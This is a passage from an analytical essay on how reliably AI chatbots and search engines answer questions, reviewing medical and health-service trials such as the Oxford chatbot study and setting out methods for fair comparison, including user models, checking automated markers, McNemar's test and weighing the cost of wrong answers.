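The last row is calculated from the paper's test statistics. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5 percent of the chatbot users' answers named one, their odds were 0.345 ÷ 0.655, or 0.53. Multiplying by 1.76 gives odds of 0.93 for the control group, which corresponds to 48 percent.

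The gap between the models and their users is much wider for conditions than for services, and the marking rule may explain part of that. Wrong conditions were not penalized, so a longer list was more likely to include a match. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that named five or six would have had a large advantage. The choice of service allowed only one answer. On that task, the models alone averaged 56.3 percent, against 43 percent for all participants together, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people who used it.

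### Facts left out and suggestions passed over

The conversations show where the right conditions got lost. The figures for the models are averages of the three.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | 68.6% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop happened largely because the models had less information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply.

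Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important. The models often didn't ask questions. Two people given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. But the symptoms both people gave can also mean meningitis, and GPT-4o could have asked the first person how the headache began.

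The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. Two of them focused their answers on a minor detail in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended that a participant in Britain call a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

The second drop, from 68.6 to under 34.5 percent, happened after the model had named a relevant condition. At best, then, people included the right suggestion in their answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were right. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7 percent were right, only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Two participants explained their choice by treating the chatbot like a person, and one said it "seemed pretty confident". A few participants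 did much better. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, one user corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

Tests without human participants did not predict how real users would do. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored over 80 percent where their users scored below 20 percent. The team also had GPT-4o act as the patient and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios. The simulated readers of search results in the Santiago and Chinese studies may also be poor predictors of how real people do, although they follow fixed rules.

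### What the control group used

Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually that of the National Health Service (NHS). Some relied on what they already knew. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that most of the control group entered the symptoms into Google or another search engine. Bean and colleagues add, based on participants' comments, that those who searched often ended up on the NHS site too. The trial ran between August and October 2024, when few people saw AI summaries in search results.

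The control group resembles a search arm, but its members chose whether to search, so the results of those who did can't be fairly separated from the results of those who answered from memory. The control and chatbot groups also overlapped in the sources they used. Participants rated how much they had relied on each source. When every control participant is paired with every chatbot user, the control participant reported relying more on search in about 70 to 73 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. That share would be 50 percent if the groups had relied on search equally, and 100 percent if every control participant had relied on it more than every chatbot user.

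The trial compares telling people to use a chatbot with leaving them to their usual methods. This comparison is useful to a health service considering offering patients a chatbot. It is less informative about search engines in general, particularly in countries without a free, well-known public website like the NHS's.

### "Better off using online searches"

On the Oxford Internet Institute's website, Bean and colleagues summarise the trial by saying that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The results for naming conditions support a similar claim. Each of the three chatbot groups did worse than the control group, and differences that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The control group was also better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions.

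None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing a service, and the gaps were all under two percentage points. With 600 responses in each group, the trial could have missed a true difference of three or four points in either direction. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The paper's abstract errs the other way by describing the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both questions, when they were clearly worse on one. Which result matters more depends on the purpose. A patient who goes to hospital in time has made the important decision correctly, even if she thinks she has a migraine. Someone who can name the condition may find it easier to look up and to explain to a doctor. Having a chatbot did not measurably help or harm the decision about seeking care. That is a weaker finding than "better off", but still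 disappointing for tools that scored 56 percent by themselves.

Another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, found that a chatbot made no overall difference to where people would seek care. Participants judged the urgency of a case before and after using a tool. Their accuracy went from 54.8 to 54.2 percent with ChatGPT, and rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada, a symptom-assessment app. ChatGPT users became worse at recognising cases that they could safely treat at home, with their accuracy on these falling from 16.3 to 8.1 percent. The trial had no group using a search engine, but the result for Ada suggests that people do not simply ignore a tool's advice.

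The Oxford participants don't seem to have noticed that the chatbots weren't helping. GPT-4o's users were as confident in their answers as the control group, and more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes. Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the chatbots helped here, as it was for the overreliant car buyers.

### Finding health services in Queensland

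A smaller Australian trial did assign people to a search engine. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, randomly gave 97 adults in Queensland either Google or Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot with web search. The participants looked for services and payments for invented patients and didn't have to diagnose them. One patient was a wheelchair user who needed help with travel costs while he looked for work.

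Copilot's users scored 68.2 percent on average and Google's 65.9 percent. The average hides larger differences between the eight tasks:

| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapy clinics offering telehealth, out of 2 | 1.47 | 1.40 |
| Nearby aged care providers, out of 2 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Service that handles aged care applications | 84% | 58% |
| Eligibility criteria for a mobility allowance, out of 6 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
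| Phone number for someone who struggles with English | 64% | 79% |
| Name and address of a mental health centre | 53% | 69% |
| Right travel subsidy | 86% | 80% |
| Contact details for the subsidy agency | 40% | 50% |

Only two differences were statistically clear, and both favoured Copilot. Its users more often named the right service for aged care applications and listed more of the criteria for the mobility allowance. Google's users did better on all three tasks that called for an exact address or contact details, though each of those gaps could be due to chance.

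Participants in this trial lost no marks for wrong information. Someone who listed six correct criteria for the allowance and four that don't exist would score higher than someone who listed five correct ones and no false ones. The scores therefore measure how much correct information people found and, like precision at k, can't be converted into an error rate.

This rule probably helped Copilot. The median answer from its users was 158 characters long, compared with 65 for Google's users, perhaps because Copilot's users could paste in the chatbot's text. A longer answer is more likely to contain something correct, and one of Copilot's two clear wins came on the task that rewarded a long list. Simmich and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Deducting a point for each false item might have narrowed or reversed Copilot's small lead.

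In this trial, people using Copilot did better than Copilot alone. When the researchers pasted the scenarios into Copilot two months earlier, it scored 58.2 percent, ten points less than its users did later. The users may have checked the linked pages or asked again when an answer looked wrong. But the earlier figure comes from only three attempts, and Microsoft may have improved Copilot in the meantime. It could also matter that the answers were easier to check than those in the Oxford tasks. Someone looking for a phone number can confirm it on the agency's website, but someone with a headache can't look up which of three suggested conditions they have.

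The Google group used something close to traditional search. Google had introduced AI Overviews in Australia a month before the trial began, but only for people logged in to an account, and the researchers told participants to use a private window. They couldn't check whether everyone did. Participants were more willing to adopt Google than Copilot, by 0.87 points on a nine-point scale, and thought Google took less effort to learn.

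### The objection that the models are old

Both trials used chatbots from 2024, which is the best reason to doubt that their results still hold. Simmich and colleagues chose Copilot because it was free and needed no account, although every paid tool they tried beforehand was substantially more accurate than the free ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether the people using them would benefit.

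More medical knowledge can't help much with naming conditions. The models in the Oxford study already found a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when they had all the facts, so a perfect model would add only five percentage points. To do much better, a newer model would have to get more facts out of people or present its suggestions more clearly. More knowledge could help more with choosing a service, because the models alone were wrong 44 percent of the time.

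Newer models may well have closed much of that gap. *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that leading models chose the right urgency for 92.4 percent of a different set of cases. Before language models were available, members of the public who could search the internet chose correctly for 74.1 percent of those cases. Nobody in that comparison used a model, so the 18-point difference does not measure how much using one would improve people's accuracy. The Oxford trial suggests that people using a model may not do as well as the model does alone. Scores also vary a lot with the cases. In a systematic review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, models working alone ranged from 58 to 76 percent and people from 47 to 62 percent.

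There is good evidence that a chatbot can get more of the facts by asking for them. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked questions before settling on a diagnosis, and were on average about 28 percent more accurate. An answer counted as correct if the diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The versions that asked questions were correct about three-quarters of the time.

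The participants described their own symptoms, so the result is more realistic than one based on invented patients. All five versions used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from the instructions. People may also accept the extra questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that people valued a chatbot that asked for context first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

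SymptomAI addresses only the first of the two points at which accuracy was lost in the Oxford conversations. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what the user decided after reading it. A list of five counts as a success even if the right condition is fourth, though the Oxford participants would often have picked another. The study also had no group using a search engine, and it treated as correct the diagnoses that participants said a doctor had given them.

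### Trials with newer chatbots

A Chinese trial comes closer to what is needed. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology randomly assigned people to DeepSeek or a search engine between April and July 2025, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials. The entry gives the number of participants as 6,360. Each read one of 48 cases, gave up to three possible diagnoses and a level of urgency, then used the assigned tool and answered again. Unlike the Oxford trial, this design measures how well people do unaided, using their first answers.

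The entry contains no results, but it lists two exclusion rules that could affect them. The researchers planned to drop anyone who answered "don't know", so the results will be of little use for estimating how often each tool leaves people without an answer. They also planned to drop search users who finished in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finished in under six. That would remove more hasty people from the DeepSeek group, and hasty people may be the most likely to accept a wrong reply. The search group could not use chatbots, but the entry doesn't mention AI summaries, which could have appeared in their search results.

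Other recent trials compare one chatbot with another. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three groups who used the Google Health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. The groups differed only in the instructions given to the chatbot.

A trial in Lahore is a direct response to the Oxford findings. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* (2026), a copy of the registry entry, describes a version of GPT-4o that must ask about symptoms before suggesting anything. It then lists possible conditions with their approximate likelihoods and recommends a level of care. This is meant to reduce both losses, since people should leave out fewer facts and be able to see which condition is listed as most likely. The comparison group gets ordinary GPT-4o. Both groups may also search the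 web, with AI Overviews switched off. The trial began in July 2026 with a target of 220 people and is due to finish in July 2027, about three years after the Oxford team tested the same model.

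## How to compare the two fairly

The seven main studies of wrong answers from chatbots, AI summaries and search engines differ in almost every choice that affects an error rate. The table lists those choices.

| Study | Questions | Search arm | Failure of the chatbot or AI summary | Failure of search | Non-answers | Human users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández-Pichel and colleagues | 150 health questions from TREC | Yes, four engines | Wrong "yes" or "no" | A page with a wrong answer or none; for simulated users, a wrong decision | Impossible for models; failures for pages; a separate count for simulated users | Simulated |
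| Liu and colleagues | 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs | Yes, three engines | A definite answer that contradicts the key | A simulated user's decision that contradicts the key | A separate count, and scores with and without them | Simulated |
| Oumi | SimpleQA, written to be hard for language models | No | An answer that doesn't match the key; support marked separately | – | Repeat searches until an overview appeared | None |
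| Tow Center | 200 news passages that Google could find | No; Google only served to select the passages | Wrong article, publisher or link | Impossible because of the selection | A separate label | None |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 questions about 15 propaganda stories | Yes, four engines | No challenge to the falsehood | Every relevant link repeats the falsehood | No separate figure | None |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Five invented car choices | Yes, one engine | The person picks the worse car | The same | Impossible, because people had to choose | Yes |
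| Bean and colleagues | Ten patients invented by doctors | In part; the control group chose its own methods, mostly search | The person picks the wrong service or names no relevant condition | The same | Naming no condition is a failure | Yes |

*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* comes closest to a fair comparison. It uses real queries, includes a search engine condition, and allows every type of system to end without an answer. But it has no human users, and its language models couldn't search the web. Both experiments with human users used invented tasks. A better test would combine the strengths of these designs, and most of the methods it needs already exist.

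### Questions that people have asked

Testers should draw their questions at random from logs of real queries, without dropping the ones that a particular system handles badly. The choice of log matters because people write longer messages to chatbots than to search engines. Nearly 80 percent of the chatbot messages that Amani and colleagues collected had more than 20 words, whereas a typical search query has two to four. Using only search logs would leave out the long requests people send to chatbots, and using only chatbot logs would test search engines on text that few people would type into them. Taking half the questions from each is a reasonable compromise.

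Kirsten and colleagues used both search queries and chatbot messages, taking 1,000 queries from Bing and 1,750 messages from a log of ChatGPT conversations. To make the ChatGPT messages work as searches, they kept only those of 4 to 75 characters that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", and dropped any that contained "you" or "your". This filtering made the systems easier to compare but removed much of what is distinctive about chatbot use.

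The alternative is to write each question twice, once for each tool, but the wording can change which system responds. When Grossman and colleagues entered full questions such as "when was the first cell phone call made", Google showed an AI Overview for 86.2 percent of them. When they entered the same questions as keywords ("first cell phone call"), the share was 76.5 percent. Testers who use two wordings should have people check that both mean the same thing.

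Yes-or-no questions are easy to mark but leave out requests for explanations and advice. A broader set would also include questions that ask for names or numbers, some that rest on false premises, and a few that nobody can answer yet, so that declining is sometimes the right reply. Scoring each kind separately keeps the comparison from depending on how many of each kind the set contains. The answer key needs a date and a source other than the systems being tested.

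### Product, version and date

The name of a chatbot doesn't tell a reader whether it searched the web. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through their APIs, with web search available:

| Model | Prompts that led to a web search |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |

In this setup, an error rate for GPT-5.3-chat would mostly measure the model's recall, while one for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would mostly measure what the model found and how it used that information. The company's hidden instructions can also change how often a model searches. When the team gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478.

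Testers should record the model, the subscription, whether they used the app or the API, whether search was on, and the date, location and device. They should put each question to all the systems within a few hours, so that a change in the news doesn't favour the one they asked last. They also need to decide whether an AI summary at the top of a results page counts as part of "search". The cleanest design tests three things separately: a chatbot with web access, the links alone, and the results page as Google shows it.

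Most large tests collect search results with software, which may not get the same results as a person would. Grossman and colleagues checked this by running 100 queries through their collection service and an author's browser at the same time. They scored how similar the two lists of sources were from 0 to 1, giving more weight to top ranks. The service's sources matched the browser's about as closely as they matched those from a second run of the service. For AI Overviews, both scores were 0.67. For ordinary results, the score was 0.79 between service and browser and 0.81 between two runs of the service. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were equally accurate.

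### From a list of links to one answer

When Kirsten and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to Google, the top ten results all got the same label (yes, no or mixed) for only 16 percent of the questions. For the rest, the answer a reader gets depends on which links she reads and believes, so testers need either a model of user behavior or real users.

A user model needs an exact definition, because small differences in the rule change the outcome. Suppose only two pages in a list of search results give a definite answer, and both say "yes". A rule that accepts two matching answers counts the list as a "yes". The diligent user in the Chinese study needs three definite answers, so the same list counts as a non-answer.

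The comparison also depends on how much of each page the simulated reader sees. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues searched the whole page for the passages that best matched the question. In most of their analysis, Kirsten and colleagues used only the title, link and short extract shown on the results page, reasoning that people rarely click. Limiting the reader to the results page would probably produce more non-answers.

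Real people are better than simulated users if the budget allows. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate patients, and these patients behaved too uniformly to be realistic. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right service or all chose the wrong one. The scenarios in which they did badly at naming conditions were also not the ones in which real people did badly. A cheap way to check the simulated lazy and diligent users would be to run them on all the questions and have real people answer a random 100.

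Participants should be able to reply "I couldn't find out". Spatharioti and colleagues required people to choose a car before moving on, so someone who had found nothing useful had to guess. Researchers should also ask participants for an answer before they use the tool, to separate what participants learned from what they already knew.

Studies should also report drop-outs and technical failures. In the Oxford trial, 101 people left after the researchers had assigned them to a group: 26 with GPT-4o, 30 with Llama 3, 25 with Command R+ and 20 in the control group. Those numbers are similar enough that drop-outs probably didn't distort the comparison. Bean and colleagues also replaced 98 participants because the chatbot didn't respond in time. That is fair if the researchers' own software was at fault. But a person at home whose chatbot times out gets no answer, and a study of reliability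 should count that.

### Marking answers and citations

Each system should get one of three marks on each question: correct, wrong or non-answer. If no AI summary appears, the user still has the links, so the full results page should be marked on what the user model or the real user gets from them.

Whether an answer is correct and whether its source supports it should be marked separately. A user model simulates a reader who always takes her answer from a page, so every definite answer from search is supported by its source, even when it is false. A combined mark such as Oumi's "trustworthy", which requires an answer to be both correct and fully supported, would therefore penalise chatbots for unsupported answers, which simulated search can't give.

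### Checking the automatic marker

Marking thousands of outputs by hand is expensive, so researchers often have a language model do it. They should compare its marks with people's on a random sample from each system, because a model can mark one kind of text more accurately than another. In the Chinese study, for example, the models' marks matched people's more often for AI summaries than for search results.

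Unequal marking errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a chatbot and a search engine are both right on 80 percent of questions, and the marker gives the opposite mark to 5 percent of chatbot answers and 15 percent of search answers:

chatbot = 80 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.05 = 77 percent

search = 80 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.15 = 71 percent

The chatbot appears to be six points better, and a larger number of questions would only make the false result look more certain.

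Agreement should also be compared with chance. Amani and colleagues had a model score replies from 1 to 5 and reported that its scores were within one point of human scores 67 to 77 percent of the time. Two markers choosing scores at random would come that close 52 percent of the time, because 13 of the 25 possible pairs of scores are within one point of each other. Cohen's kappa, which the Chinese study used, corrects for chance agreement.

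Bean and colleagues give a better example of how to check automated scoring. Participants typed the names of conditions, often with spelling mistakes, and software compared them with the doctors' list. The team scored 200 answers by hand and used them to decide how different two spellings could be and still match. When up to 20 percent of the characters could differ, the software accepted two wrong answers and missed two right ones. Choosing the limit on one sample and testing it on another would have been slightly better.

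The marker has to be checked on a large enough sample. If it makes no mistakes in 25 independent checks, its true error rate could still be as high as 11 percent. If it makes none in 300, the limit falls to 1 percent. Testers should also record the marker's version as carefully as the chatbot's. In describing its own test, Oumi names GPT-5 as the judge of accuracy in one paragraph and GPT-4 in another.

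### Repeat runs

The same question can produce different sources and a different answer a minute later. Researchers often measure the change in sources by running a query twice and dividing the number of pages that appear in both runs by the number that appear in either. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found an overlap of 18 percent for AI Overviews and 45 percent for ordinary results. If each list had ten pages, the two runs would share about three pages for the overviews and six for the ordinary results.

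Much of that difference may be there from the start, because Grossman and colleagues found that even simultaneous runs overlapped only partly. The table gives the average overlap in percent. The two studies used different queries, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| | AI Overviews | Gemini | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same time, same device | 66 | 46 | 78 |
| Same time, phone and desktop | 55 | – | 69 |
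| Two months apart | 18 | – | 45 |

Changing the city made almost no difference, but trivial edits to the question did, such as writing "what's" for "what is" or leaving out the question mark. These edits lowered the similarity of sources from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary results, on the scale that gives more weight to top ranks.

A right-or-wrong score misses this instability in the sources when the answer stays the same. The instability matters to someone who wants to find yesterday's page again and to two people checking each other's facts, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the answer. Kirsten and colleagues found that the answers covered about as many topics after two months as before, despite the new sources.

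Changes in the answer itself are more serious. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that call for "yes", "no" or a mixed answer, then asked them again five minutes later. They set randomness to its minimum where the systems allowed it. The answer still changed on 9 percent of questions for GPT-4o with optional search and on 27 percent for Perplexity's Sonar. For AI Overviews, it changed on 17 percent in one round and 11 percent in another. A language model sorted the replies into "yes", "no" and mixed, so inconsistent sorting may account for some of these changes.

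An average score can hide changes in a chatbot's answers from one day to the next. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right on Monday and 80 right on Tuesday. It might fail on the same 20 questions both times. Or it might get only 65 right on both days, with another 15 right only on Monday and a different 15 right only on Tuesday. A person who asked twice would have a chance to notice a problem on those 30 questions, but asking again wouldn't help if the chatbot failed on the same 20 both times. Testers should run each question at least three times on different days and publish both the average score and how often the mark changed.

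### McNemar's test

When two systems answer the same questions, the most informative questions are those on which only one of them succeeds. McNemar's test uses only these. In this invented example, a chatbot gets 85 of 100 questions right and a search engine gets 75:

| | Search right | Search not right |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot right | 70 | 15 |
| Chatbot not right | 5 | 10 |

The two systems had the same result on 80 questions, so those questions don't help rank them. The chatbot did better on 15 of the other 20. If the systems were equally good, each of those 20 would be like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, about 4 percent of the time. That is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the difference is statistically significant.

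The total scores alone don't determine whether the gap is significant. With the same scores of 85 and 75, the chatbot could have been right on 22 questions that the search engine got wrong, and wrong on 12 that the search engine got right. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 12 percent of the time, so the ten-point gap would no longer be significant. Readers need the results for each question, which few news reports about error rates include.

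With 50 questions, a gap of fewer than six questions, or 12 percentage points, can't be significant at the 5 percent level. Even if one system wins every disagreement, a result of five to none would happen by chance 6 percent of the time, and six to none 3 percent. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues used sets of 50 questions and found no significant difference between GPT-4 and ChatGPT in seven of nine comparisons, which is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

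One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the test. Adding a worked example to the expert prompt raised text-davinci-002 from 34 to 37 right answers out of 50, and the paper marks this improvement as significant. But if three answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, a split that uneven would happen by chance a quarter of the time in the ordinary two-sided test.

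McNemar's test handles only two outcomes, so researchers who grade answers with three marks should run it twice, once for correct answers and once for wrong ones. One system can have significantly more correct answers and significantly fewer wrong ones than the other, or more of both. The test also assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions concern one news story, as in NPR's experiment, or if testers repeat each question, researchers should first combine the results for that story or question.

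### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose that a test with 1,000 questions produces these invented results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Non-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 860 | 100 | 40 |
| Search | 780 | 70 | 150 |

The chatbot has higher end-to-end accuracy, at 86 percent against 78, but search has higher conditional accuracy, at 91.8 percent (780 ÷ 850) against 89.6 (860 ÷ 960). To choose between the tools, a person has to know how much worse it is to be misled than to get no answer.

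Let a non-answer cost 1 and a wrong answer cost *w*. The total losses are:

chatbot = 100w + 40

search = 70w + 150

They are equal when 30*w* = 110, so *w* is about 3.7. The chatbot is the better choice below that value, and search is better above it. Someone settling a bet about a film might put *w* at 1, because being wrong is hardly worse than not knowing. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together might put it at 50.

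This calculation assumes that people believe every wrong answer. Suppose instead that users catch 10 percent of the chatbot's errors and 40 percent of the search engine's, perhaps because the links disagree, and that a caught error leaves them without an answer. The chatbot then has 90 wrong answers and 50 non-answers, and search has 42 and 178:

chatbot = 90w + 50

search = 42w + 178

Now the losses are equal when 48w = 128, so *w* is about 2.7. The table shows both versions:

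| Cost of a wrong answer | Chatbot, no errors caught | Search, no errors caught | Chatbot, some caught | Search, some caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 220 | 140 | 220 |
| 3 | 340 | 360 | 320 | 304 |
| 5 | 540 | 500 | 500 | 388 |
| 10 | 1,040 | 850 | 950 | 598 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, the better tool depends on whether people catch errors, even though the marks for the two systems are identical. End-to-end accuracy can't reflect this because it treats wrong answers and non-answers as equally bad, as in the first row of the table, where the chatbot wins comfortably. Ranking by accuracy alone makes the same assumption, which is reasonable for trivia but not for questions about medicines.

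Suspicion can also lead users to reject right answers. If the search users who catch 40 percent of errors reject 5 percent of the right answers, they lose another 39 answers, and the break-even point rises from 2.7 to about 3.5. The time spent reading through links can be counted in the same way. If it is as bad for each search user as a twentieth of a non-answer, the search loss in the first version rises by 50 and the break-even point rises from 3.7 to 5.3.

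The break-even point is also less precise than it looks. Suppose both tools got the same 40 questions wrong, the chatbot alone got another 60 wrong, and search alone got another 30 wrong. McNemar's test leaves little doubt that the chatbot makes more errors, since chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 500 tests. But the gap of 30 wrong answers has a 95 percent margin of error of about 18 either way. If the gap in non-answers stays at 110, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 2 to 9. A person could use a test of this size to choose a tool for trivia or for questions about dangerous medicines, but not for much in between, so publishing the range would be more useful than naming a winner.

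### The range of claims

An answer can be true and still leave out what the person needed. If someone asks about a medicine's side effects and the chatbot correctly lists three common ones, a marker will probably give it full credit even if it omits a rare one that needs urgent treatment. The omission matters more if the chatbot gives every user the same three.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured how many different claims language models make about a subject. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and worded the request for each topic in 200 ways, including "write me an essay about" the topic. The models answered from training alone and again with extracts from web pages in the prompt. Another model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same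 thing.

Counting the groups would give a claim that appears once as much weight as one that appears in every reply. The team used a measure from ecology called Hill-Shannon diversity, which biologists use to count species:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here *p* is the share of all claims that belong to one group, and the sum runs over all groups. If a model makes four different claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one of the four makes up 70 percent of its claims and the others 10 percent each, the diversity is only 2.6, because a reader will mostly see the same claim.

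Wright and colleagues compared the models with up to 40 pages from a Google search for the name of each topic. The search pages had an average diversity of 3,110, which was 18.7 percent higher than the 2,621 of GPT-5, the most diverse model. The true gap is probably larger. Longer samples contain more rare claims, so the researchers cut the models' samples to a similar level of completeness, but the search sample was often less complete than that.

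Adding web pages to the prompt widened the models' range from an average of about 940 to about 1,600. Newer models generally had a wider range than older ones. Larger models had a narrower range than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the same material. Making a chatbot larger could therefore improve its accuracy but narrow what its users read.

More variety isn't always better, because the diversity score doesn't measure accuracy. A page that wrongly dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1979 would raise the score for search. The comparison also describes what a whole population might read rather than what one person would, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot about democracy in 200 ways or opens 40 pages.

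For a single search, the difference in coverage may be small. For each query, Kirsten and colleagues listed the main ideas that came up across all the systems and checked how many each system mentioned. Google's ordinary results covered 78 percent on average, and the AI systems covered 71 to 78 percent. The gap was wider on the queries where the systems agreed least, many of them vague, such as "what is an example of inequality?" On those queries, the ordinary results covered a median of 67 percent, AI Overviews 55 percent and GPT-4o with optional search 48 percent. The team counted broad ideas rather than single claims. For the ordinary results, they counted only ideas in the titles and extracts, so someone who opened the pages would have found more.

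To count omissions, a test can have experts list in advance the points a good answer should contain, then check which of them each person can name after using the tool. It should also count false points.
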